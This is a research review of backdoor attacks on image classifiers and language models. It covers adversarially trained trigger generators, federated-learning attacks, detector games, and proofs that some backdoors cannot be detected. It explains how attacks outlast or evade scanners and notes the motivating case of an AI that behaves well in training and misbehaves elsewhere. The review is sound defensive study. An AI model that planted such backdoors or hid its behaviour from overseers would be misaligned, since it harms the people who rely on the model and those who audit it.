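Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since in each round the detector trains only on outputs from the clean model and the latest backdoored one, and nothing rewards it for still detecting the ordinary backdoor. But the paper does not report how the detector scored on CIFAR-10 models with the ordinary backdoor before the game, so it may never have been able to recognise them.

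If detectors forget, the game can cycle even when every player responds perfectly. Suppose there are two attacks, A and B, and two detectors, one that catches only A and one that catches only B. No pairing of one attack with one detector is stable, because the attacker uses B against the first detector, the defender switches to the second, the attacker goes back to A, and the defender returns to the first.

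A game like this still has an equilibrium if each side may choose at random. Grnarova and colleagues use this result to define the duality gap for mixtures of models. A defender who picks each detector half the time catches half of the attacks, whatever the attacker does. Running both detectors on every model would catch all of them but raise more false alarms. This is one reason for a defender to keep its old detectors. Keeping them also fits the xy game, where the average of past positions approaches the equilibrium but the newest position does not.

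### Where AdvBDGen stops

AdvBDGen, the paraphrase generator, also trains against opponents that keep learning, and its weak discriminator eventually catches up with the strong one. In their appendices, Pathmanathan and colleagues plot both discriminators' accuracy during training.

Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore recommend taking the generator from a point in training where the difference between the two accuracies is large, but they do not say how large. The published curves come from a weak discriminator with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas the main experiments used one with 1.1 billion, so the best stopping point may differ.

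The generator also never trains against the latest discriminators. Its feedback comes from slightly outdated frozen copies, which Pathmanathan and colleagues refresh periodically to keep the training stable.

This procedure selects a good point in an unfinished game and does not depend on convergence. That is not a problem for the attack itself, because the triggers only have to install a backdoor, which Pathmanathan and colleagues test separately on victim models. It does weaken any claim that a small model is unable to detect the triggers. A weak discriminator that misses them halfway through training may recognise them later, and the curves suggest that it would. One could test this directly by freezing the chosen generator and training a new small discriminator on its output until the accuracy stopped rising.

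### A test that would support the claim

The same idea works as a convergence test for *Game of Trojans* or any similar attack. The test starts after the attacker has finished, and each part guards against one of the problems above.

**The tester should train new detectors from scratch.** Grnarova and colleagues start from the current opponent to save time, but a detector that starts with reversed scores may keep them, as on SpeechCommand. The tester should try several network sizes, including some larger than the attacker trained against, and train each until the AUC stops rising. The models used for scoring must differ from those used for training.

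**The test set should include old attacks**, both ordinary backdoors and the attacker's models from earlier rounds. They show whether the detector can still catch earlier attacks and whether it works at all. If its AUC is 0.5 on both the new attack and a plain BadNets patch, the detector is probably faulty. AUC should be calculated separately for each attack, because an AUC of 1 on one attack and 0 on another average to 0.5, which looks like chance.

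**A convergence check should include repeats of the whole game with different random seeds.** All the models from one game share the same history of opponents, so adding models cannot replace adding games, although it does make each test more precise. With 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, a guessing detector would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, a much narrower range than with 32 of each. Sahabandu and colleagues report that each game takes 46 to 78 hours, so ten repetitions on one data set would take between 19 and 33 days on similar hardware, or less if run in parallel.

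After the new detector has trained, the attacker should train against it again, and then the defender should take another turn, with the AUC reported after each side trains. AUCs that stay near 0.5 through several such exchanges would be consistent with indistinguishable models. If the AUC jumps between 0 and 0.9, whichever side trained last is winning. An AUC well below 0.5 counts as a detection.

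Passing would show only that an attack was undetectable by the kinds of detector the tester tried, given the effort the tester spent on them.

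## Whether a larger generator makes an attack more resilient

An attacker whose triggers are caught by a retrained detector might switch to a larger trigger generator, but the published evidence does not settle whether this would help. It might, because larger language models write more naturally and can follow subtler patterns. LIRA, AdvBDGen and an attack called IBA each include a comparison of two generators, but none of these comparisons varies only the generator's size and measures the attack against a fixed defence.

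An attack can also become more successful without becoming more resilient, because resilience here means the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after a defence.

### Five kinds of capacity

Papers on backdoors call several different things "larger" or "stronger", and each affects the attack in its own way.

| What grows | How it could help the attack | How it could hurt the attack |
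|---|---|---|
| The generator | It can fit triggers more closely to each input and vary them more | It can outpace the classifier it trains with, or make triggers too subtle for the victim to learn |
| The victim model | It has room for a backdoor beside its normal task and can learn subtler triggers | It may memorise more of the poisoned data, which some scanners extract |
| The attacker's discriminators | A strong one can confirm that a subtle trigger is learnable | If it is more capable than the victim, it may approve triggers that the victim cannot learn |
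| The defender's detector | With few reference models, a large detector may overfit and miss new attacks | It can represent subtler differences between clean and backdoored models |
| The attacker's computing budget | The attacker can train for longer, try more generators and rehearse against more scanners | Long training against one detector can leave traces that another detector finds |

Parameter count is only a rough measure of a model's capacity. Learning theory has more exact measures, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way.

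### What extra capacity is used for

There is a simple argument that a larger generator cannot be worse. Suppose that the larger network can imitate anything the smaller one does. If L(g) is the loss that generator g is trained to minimise, then

min of L(g) over large generators ≤ min of L(g) over small generators

The inequality holds because an attacker who can use large generators can also use any small one. But it compares only the values of L for the best generator of each size, which training may not find. LIRA's loss rewards triggers that make the classifier assign images to the target class while keeping the visible change within a limit. It has no term for surviving a defence, so a lower loss doesn't imply a more resilient attack.

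For AdvBDGen, the attack that rewrites prompts, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained two generators from the same seven-billion-parameter model and changed only the discriminators. One generator repeated a single phrase, while the other varied its triggers. Both were large enough to produce varied triggers, but only the second generator's training objective rewarded them.

A stronger generator can also disrupt training. Doan and colleagues warn that LIRA's training is especially likely to go wrong if the generator and classifier are unequal in strength. If the generator quickly finds triggers that work, the backdoor part of the classifier's loss falls to almost zero, and the classifier may improve slowly or not at all on clean images. Their alternating schedule is meant to prevent this, but they did not test how large a generator it works with.

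### Comparisons between generators

LIRA's generator can be an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, or a U-Net, a more complex network that also passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. Doan and colleagues report no significant difference in performance between them. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) call the difference slight in *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*. Neither document gives figures for the difference or compares the two generators under a defence. The main experiments used the autoencoder to make triggers for handwritten digits and the U-Net for the other three data sets, so the published results never show both on the same images.

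Even with figures, the comparison would provide little evidence about resilience. LIRA's ASR without a defence was already about 100% on all four data sets, so a better generator could hardly raise it. The autoencoder's listed layers have only about 290,000 parameters in total, and the attack remained nearly as successful when Doan and colleagues cut the limit on pixel changes from 0.005 to 0.002. The task therefore does not seem to have been hard for the generators. A harder task or a defence might reveal a difference between them. The two networks also differ in design, so an advantage for the U-Net could come from its direct connections rather than its size.

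*IBA*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, describes an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The attacker controls one participant, trains a generator against that participant's copy, and then gradually trains the backdoor into the shared model. Like LIRA, *IBA* reports no significant difference between an autoencoder and a U-Net, and gives no figures. The two papers share an author and use similar wording, so this is weak support for LIRA's claim. The *IBA* supplement reports many other experiments but not this comparison.

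IBA provides evidence that an attack with a generator can outlast one with fixed triggers. Nguyen and colleagues let an attacker take part in training for a few hundred rounds, then removed it and continued training. On handwritten digits, IBA's ASR was 99.9% when the attacker left and 99.1% after 250 more rounds. The ASR of an older attack, which splits a fixed trigger among four participants, fell from 99.7% to 38.6%. On CIFAR-10, IBA fell from 87.5% to 83.2% and the older attack from 69.6% to 42.6%. But IBA can also direct its changes to weights that honest participants rarely update, so the generator may not be the reason the backdoor lasted. Nguyen and colleagues also did not vary the generator's size in this test.

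AdvBDGen comes closest to comparing sizes, because Pathmanathan and colleagues used generators with 7 and 12 billion parameters. They chose these two models to show that the method works with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The 7-billion-parameter model had no instruction tuning, and they did not tell it to paraphrase. They told the 12-billion-parameter model to paraphrase each prompt in a particular style. The generators therefore differed in prior training and task as well as size.

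The smaller generator's output contained repeated sentences and stray spaces, while the larger generator's did not. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute these flaws to the lack of instruction tuning and of any request to paraphrase. The flaws might help a defender who reads the training data, but the backdoor did not depend on them. In one published example, it still worked after the researchers deleted the extra text.

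The resilience tests do not show whether a larger generator helps. In the main unlearning experiment, every trigger came at the start of the prompt, which is the format Pathmanathan and colleagues describe for the generator without instruction tuning. They report no matching experiment with the 12-billion-parameter model. Both generators also learned through small LoRA adapters, so training changed only a small fraction of either model's weights. Their total sizes, 7 and 12 billion parameters, are therefore a better indication of what the models knew beforehand than of how much they could learn about making triggers.

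One comparison in AdvBDGen suggests that size alone is not enough. The untrained 12-billion-parameter paraphraser did not reliably install a backdoor, while the 7-billion-parameter model produced working triggers after training against the two discriminators. A larger model with the same training might still do better than either.

### Larger victims

A larger victim model may have spare capacity after learning its normal task. A backdoor could use that capacity without disturbing the rest of the network much. In a small network, the backdoor might have to change weights that the normal task also uses, and those changes would be easier to find by inspecting the weights.

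*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports some support for an earlier conjecture that spare capacity can hide a trigger. Its detector learns from the weights of models already known to be clean or backdoored. In one round of TrojAI, these models were built on three language models, RoBERTa, Electra and DistilBERT, and performed three tasks. The detector had the most difficulty with question answering, and on that task it did worse on RoBERTa than on the other two, which are less complex.

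The three language models also differ in training and design, and the paper compares them on only one task. Its other results are mixed. In a test on small pictures of clothing, the detector at first did very poorly on a simple network and even worse on a convolutional one, which the paper describes as higher-capacity. But networks trained from random starting weights can store the same function with their units in a different order. After the detector sorted the weights by value, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both types of network, so much of the apparent effect of capacity had come from how the detector processed the weights.

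The conjecture is about capacity relative to the task, so a better test keeps the network fixed and changes the task. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used ResNet-18 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Without sorting, the linear detector had an AUC of 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100, as expected if the harder task left less spare capacity to hide a backdoor. With sorting, the AUC was 1.00 on both, so any spare capacity on CIFAR-10 did not hide the backdoors from the improved detector.

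Results from other scanners suggest that the victim model's size matters most when the defender relies on weights. In TrojAI, weight analysis did best on small models, while trigger inversion did especially well on the larger models of the later phases. Lelle's weight-based detector was much worse on the larger of two language models, but the detector that tried out phrases worked on both. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attention-based scanner caught the same share of backdoored models on its smallest base model as on one about 30 times the size. In a larger victim model, the traces of a backdoor in the weights may therefore be harder to detect, even if the behaviour that the trigger causes is not.

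IBA's results seem at first to show a very large benefit from a larger victim model. Nguyen and colleagues tested three shared models against defences that act while the server combines updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others. RLR adjusts each weight's learning rate according to whether participants agree on the direction of change. The table gives the ASR at the end of training. In the last row, the attacker also keeps its update close to the previous shared model.

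| Defence | Digits, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 85.6% | 94.5% |
| RLR | 12.6% | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Krum | 14.1% | 27.1% | 86.6% |
| Krum, attacker limits its update | 87.5% | 50.3% | 85.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Tiny ImageNet results mainly to the size of ResNet-18, which they say makes the difference between poisoned and honest neurons less predictable. But they point out that Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and that the participants' data differed widely, so honest updates varied a lot and gave the defences a poor basis for comparison. The starting points also differed, since the digit model began untrained and the other two were already partly trained.

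The last row shows how much the ASR can change while the victim stays the same. On digits, keeping the update close to the shared model raised the ASR under Krum from 14.1% to 87.5%, slightly above both Krum figures for the largest victim. A third version of the attack, which also scaled up the update, scored only 17.3% on the same test. Because the ASR varies this much between versions of the attack, these results cannot show that the victim's size caused the difference between columns.

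Older comparisons of victim models also mix differences in size with differences in design. In a 2023 study of trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate, Abad and colleagues attacked four kinds of image classifier (ResNet, VGG, AlexNet and GoogLeNet). Size is not a reliable guide to ability across these designs, since AlexNet has several times as many parameters as GoogLeNet but classifies images less accurately. A study of victim size would need several sizes of one design, trained on the same data.

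If spare capacity hides backdoors, a defender could require smaller models. The paper on linear weight classification proposes this and calls it unexplored. A company that needs a classifier for 43 traffic signs could choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because there is no single task for judging how much of its capacity is spare.

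### Detectors with fewer parameters than their targets

*Game of Trojans* argues that attackers should win because detectors usually have far fewer parameters than the models they inspect. But the two have very different tasks. The attacked model may have to recognise a thousand kinds of object, while the detector only has to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and one reliable difference between backdoored and clean models would be enough for that.

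The linear detector is a strong counterexample. It calculates an AUC for each weight, which measures how well that weight separates known clean models from known backdoored ones. The models often have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, but the detector keeps only the 1,000 with AUCs furthest from 0.5 in either direction. It combines these in a logistic regression, which has one adjustable number per chosen weight and one for the threshold. In TrojAI rounds, this small detector had an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers, 0.97 on question-answering models and 1.00 on one set of models trained by reinforcement learning.

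The detector failed in a round of object-detection models, where its AUC was 0.52 and the best competing method's was 0.93. More parameters would probably not have helped, because the models and triggers in the test differed from those in the training set. The detector generally needed about 50 relevant training models to work well.

The attackers in those rounds had not trained against the detector, whereas those in *Game of Trojans* do. An attacker who knew which 1,000 weights mattered could try to adjust them. But the results of *Game of Trojans* do not support its argument about size either, because reversing the scores of a detector of the same size would have separated the final models almost perfectly. A larger detector might have been easier to retrain, but the experiments did not vary detector size.

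### A large generator on the defender's side

Defenders can use large generators too. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to reconstruct triggers in text. The victim model is BERT, a much smaller language model used to classify film reviews, hate speech or news. The defender has the poisoned training data but does not know which examples are poisoned.

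The method has three stages:

- The defender trains a model on the poisoned data and identifies the target class from the examples whose confidence changes most early in training.
- The large model reads examples from that class, guesses what pattern might be the trigger and adds it to examples from other classes. The backdoored model's losses show how well the guess worked, and the large model revises its instructions and tries again.
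- The defender retrains the victim on examples that carry the reconstructed trigger and have their correct labels.

The large model's weights stay fixed. The search improves only the model's written instructions, which avoids the difficulty of applying gradient descent to text.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on each of three data sets. On average, BadLLM-TG cut the ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 percentage points, though the abstract gives the drop as 76.2%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The next-best defence left an average ASR of 28.0%. BadLLM-TG had the lowest ASR in eight of the twelve tests but was well behind in some others. In hate-speech recognition with a sentence-structure trigger, it left an ASR of 29.1%, compared with 0.8% for a rival defence. On film reviews, removing the same kind of trigger reduced clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%.

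Zhang and colleagues did not vary the generator's size, so these results cannot show whether a 7-billion-parameter model would have done as well. They kept the 70-billion-parameter model and removed parts of the method. The table gives the attack success rate on the hate-speech data after these removals.

| Trigger | Full method | Without repeated refinement | Without feedback from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
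| Rare word | 18.5% | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 7.8% | 100.0% | 66.1% |
| Sentence structure | 29.1% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Writing style | 11.3% | 61.6% | 55.6% |

Without refinement, the large model did nothing to stop the fixed-sentence trigger. Similarly, AdvBDGen's 12-billion-parameter model needed training before its paraphrases could install a backdoor. Both generators did badly until the researchers gave them feedback about whether their triggers worked.

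The experiment is also weak evidence about what happens when attacker and defender both use large generators. All four attacks apply a fixed word, sentence, style or structure, and the poisoning rate was 20% in the main tests and never below 10%. AdvBDGen alters only 1% to 5% of the data and fits the wording to each prompt, so the defender's model would have fewer poisoned examples to work from, and they would have less in common. BadLLM-TG also looks for a target class, and there is none in a chatbot that writes harmful answers to many different questions. A large model might still recognise the pattern in AdvBDGen's paraphrases, since AdvBDGen designs its triggers so that a capable model can learn them, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

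### An experiment that varies only size

A direct test would use a family of language models trained on the same kind of data, in several sizes, such as from one to 30 billion parameters. The tester would train each model as an AdvBDGen-style generator, with the same instructions, discriminators and limit on how far a prompt's meaning may change. Including a copy of each model without this training would separate the effects of size and training.

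Training budgets can be equal in prompts or in computing power. If every generator sees the same number of prompts, the larger ones use more computing power. If every generator gets the same computing power, a model four times as large gets roughly a quarter as many training steps. The first comparison tests whether a larger generator is better for an attacker with plenty of hardware, and the second tests whether it is a better use of the same computing power. Both need a stopping rule fixed in advance, because the best AdvBDGen generator comes from the middle of training, and that point may arrive earlier for some sizes than for others.

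The tester should keep the victim, the prompts the attacker alters and their share of the data the same for every generator, and should run each defence from scratch against each one. A detector trained on a small generator's triggers may miss a large generator's triggers simply because they are unfamiliar, so the tester should train a new detector for every generator, with the same number of examples and the same budget. Unlearning should likewise use triggers from the generator under test. Safety training and latent adversarial training need no examples of triggers, but the tester still has to run them separately on each backdoored victim.

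The tester should report the ASR before and after every defence. Suppose that a small generator's ASR falls from 50% to 30%, while a large one's falls from 70% to 42%. The large generator still has the higher ASR, but both have lost 40% of their initial ASR, so the large one is more effective but no more resilient. The tester could then lower the share of poisoned data used with the large generator until its ASR also starts at 50%, and repeat the defence. A clean model would provide the baseline, since AdvBDGen's way of counting successes gives even a model without a backdoor an ASR of about 16%.

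Detecting small differences between generators would need more data than Pathmanathan and colleagues used. With 512 test prompts and an ASR near 50%, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points between two equally good generators if each faced its own sample of prompts. Training also varies from run to run, so each size needs several generators and victims. Testing four sizes with three generators each would require at least 12 backdoored victims, and testing four defences would add 48 defended ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained their generators on six workstation graphics cards, so a university group should be able to train at least the smaller sizes.

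A larger generator makes an attack more resilient if, from the same starting ASR, the attack keeps more of its success than one with a smaller generator when each faces defences trained against it. If the larger generator helps only against detectors trained on another generator's triggers, the defender could remove that advantage by collecting examples of the new triggers or by training a similar generator to produce them.

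## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Experiments can test an attack only against detectors that someone has built. A proof can cover every detector of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only under assumptions that real attackers and defenders may not meet. Some proofs about backdoors favour the defender and others the attacker, depending largely on how the backdoor gets into the model and whether the defender ever sees a triggered input.

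### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 to every input:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
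4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to tell which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw labelled examples from it. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender's confidence is its probability of winning against the strongest possible attacker, and random guessing gives a confidence of 1/2.

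In this game, the trigger is a complete input, not a sticker that works on any photograph. The defender checks an input as it arrives, as STRIP does, whereas a scanner checks a model before use. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work, described below, had shown that a defender who has only the model cannot detect some backdoors.

The trigger is drawn after the attacker has fixed f, because an attacker who knew the trigger first could make detection impossible even for an extremely simple class. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could pick the f that outputs 1 on the trigger, and then an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one random special input, together with an unrelated random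 input, and could do no better than guess at random.

Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, but the game picks the trigger at random, so it covers only attack methods that would work for whatever trigger is drawn. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the case that motivates them, an AI system that cooperates in training and misbehaves elsewhere, because the inputs on which such a system misbehaves are not chosen at random.

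### VC dimension and the defender's best confidence

The class of functions represents everything the attacker could deliver, such as all networks with a certain architecture. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it. An interval can contain both, either or neither of the points 3 and 5, which gives all four labellings. But no interval contains 3 and 7 without containing 5, and likewise for any three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

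Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The full proof gives the constants. For a class with VC dimension d, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below 1/2. The table applies these limits to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

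| Share of ordinary inputs changed (ε) | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Limit on any defender's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |

The defender almost always wins when ε is one in a million, but no defender can do better than chance against the strongest attacker when ε is 1%. Because of the constants in the bounds, the proofs don't settle what happens in the wide range between these values.

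The defender's chances depend on the product of ε and the class's VC dimension, so capacity matters as much as ε. If ε is one in a million, a class with a VC dimension of a million would reduce the defender to guessing, while a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 is nearly safe. This is the clearest formal link between capacity and resilience, and it fits the conjecture that spare capacity in a victim model can hide a backdoor. But the result concerns the capacity of the model that the attacker delivers. It does not show that a larger trigger generator would help the attacker, because the game does not include one.

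The limit in the last column is also a worst case over distributions and functions. The BadNets traffic-sign model lost about three percentage points of clean accuracy, so it disagreed with its clean counterpart on at least about 3% of signs. If the two-label result carried over to that task, a VC dimension of about 35 would be enough for some attacker to reduce the defender to guessing. Yet scanners easily find ordinary BadNets patches, so a function class can contain undetectable backdoors that the usual attacks don't produce.

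### Why the bound holds

The limit on the defender comes from functions with random labels. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can label some set of 1,000 inputs in any way. The attacker tosses a coin for each of these labels to get f, then reverses the trigger's label to get f\*. Since f\* is exactly as random as f, the defender can't use it to tell which input is the trigger.

If all 1,000 inputs are equally common, this changes a share of 0.001. When ε is smaller, the attacker has to make one input very common and the others rare enough to satisfy the limit. No permitted backdoor can change the common input, so the defender can accept it, but the defender still has to guess on the rare ones. The rare inputs make up a share (d − 1)ε, and guesses are wrong half the time, which gives the upper limit of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

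To reach the guaranteed confidence, the defender learns a new function from examples of the suspect function, then compares the two functions' outputs on the suspect input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 examples. The chance that any of them fall where f and f\* disagree is at most 200,000 × 0.000001, or 0.2. If none do, the examples are the same as if they had come from the clean function. A known prediction method then has an average error of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.005, on a new random input.

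The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote, which makes the first kind of failure negligible. The second kind remains, so the total chance of failure is at most 0.015, which gives the 98.5% in the table. This step requires a random trigger because the error of 0.005 is an average over random inputs. An attacker who chose the trigger could pick an input on which the prediction method fails.

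In this game, a backdoor that changes fewer ordinary inputs is easier to detect because the defender's examples are less likely to include its effects.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough.

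If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from labelled examples, the defender can use it instead of the slow prediction method. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability. The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in this class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted backdoor to insert, and the defender can accept everything.

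Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, leading to a leaf that determines the output. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits and the tree has at most 100 leaves. The defender rejects any input that lands in a leaf reached by fewer than one in 2,000 inputs. If the tree is clean, this wrongly rejects at most 5% of inputs.

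This catches backdoors because the trigger usually reaches a leaf of the backdoored tree that few other inputs reach. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees, and the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. If ε is below one in four million, at least one of the two leaves must therefore receive fewer than one in 2,000 inputs. Because the trigger is random, that leaf is rarely the one in the original tree, so it is usually the one in the backdoored tree. A leaf that so few inputs reach needs a long list of conditions, all of which are on the path to it. The defender can find this path by running the tree once, without any examples.

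The same approach is hard to extend to other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simpler one on a single input. Yet every gate in the formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a search for rare signals there would find nothing.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave the same way. The attacker can then flip a scrambled function's answer on one input, and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows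 far more slowly than 1/ε.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network might be hard to interpret in a less formal sense. They leave open whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable.

### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect

A scanner has a harder task than the defender in this game, because it has to judge a model without a suspect input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to treat this case formally. It compares an honest training algorithm with an attacker's version of it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can determine which of the two produced a model. The paper's two main constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of defenders.

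The first construction works on any classifier, but only against a defender who can query the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, and an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. The construction does not hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it.

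The second construction resists detection by a defender who has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain networks with one hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random numbers that training never changes, and its units compute either cosines (random Fourier features) or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. For cosine networks, detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems of the kind used in modern cryptography. For ReLU networks, it would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether random vectors vary slightly more than expected along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

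The second construction's trigger is the same small change to every input, so anyone who learns it can use it. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without a prompt-specific or image-specific trigger. Khilar notes that such proofs also rule out reliable trigger recovery, because a defender who recovered a trigger could test it and detect the backdoor.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the cosine construction on different grounds. They point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

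A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some smoothness conditions, averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input removes the effect of small triggers, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger. Further training is less promising because an attacker can convert any network into one that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A customer could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier used them, but this works only when the customer knows exactly which training algorithm to run.

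### Extensions to deeper networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attacker changes some weights in the final layers and covers the changes with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

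The comparison with a noisy copy is the main weakness. Ordinary suppliers do not add this noise, so a defender who could recognise it might reject the model. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector should accept any model that does its task and contains no backdoor, including the noisy copy. That is reasonable for a general scanner, but a platform could still require suppliers to explain unusual weights.

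In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. The proof assumes that the noise leaves the original model's answers unchanged, but clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about eight percentage points. A customer who knew the original's accuracy might notice an eight-point loss without examining any weights. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers what happens as networks grow, not how well a detector does at a particular size.

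Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a defender with unlimited computing time. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers;
- the remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

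The trainer of the backdoored network knows a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the network's output almost the same, so the backdoor has no target class. In one demonstration on clothing pictures, the output for an altered ankle boot was much closer to the output for the original than to the output for a different ankle boot. An attacker might use this backdoor to make a system treat two different inputs as equivalent.

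Unlimited computing time does not help detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too. There are so many possible inputs that some must be almost identical after compression, so an exhaustive search would find these pairs in any network. The dishonest trainer has arranged to know some of them in advance, but for everyone else, finding comparable pairs is as hard as solving certain lattice problems.

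These backdoors are almost undetectable. Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is then √(100/10,000), or 0.1. At that distance, if half the networks had backdoors, the best possible detector would classify 55% of all the networks correctly.

### What a poisoner cannot hide

All these undetectable backdoors require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection from detection.

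The verifier, in Kaneko's terms, is the rule that decides whether an input activates the backdoor. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, the attacker needs the victim's training procedure to infer this rule from labelled examples and apply it correctly to new inputs. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it to obtain a model that recognises triggered inputs equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the victim's training will not learn it either, and the backdoor will not work.

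A secret key does not change this. A defender with full access can read a key that is part of the input. A key in the weights got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input contained 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which inputs were triggers. In the easy version the rule depended on one secret position, and in the hard version on a secret combination of all 16. The table gives the ranges across the four models after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is averaged over triggered and other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

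| Rule | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret combination of all positions | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised much of their training data but could not recognise new triggers. Three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics gave results like those for the easy rule. The attacker's accuracy was 0.79 to 0.90, and the defender's was never more than two points lower.

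The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative, labelled examples of triggered inputs. A scanner usually has none, because nobody has seen the trigger. A trigger that is a single secret phrase is among the easiest to learn from examples, but it may be very hard to guess without them. Kaneko's result therefore limits how well a poisoned backdoor can resist reconstruction after defenders have observed it, but does not show that they can detect it beforehand.

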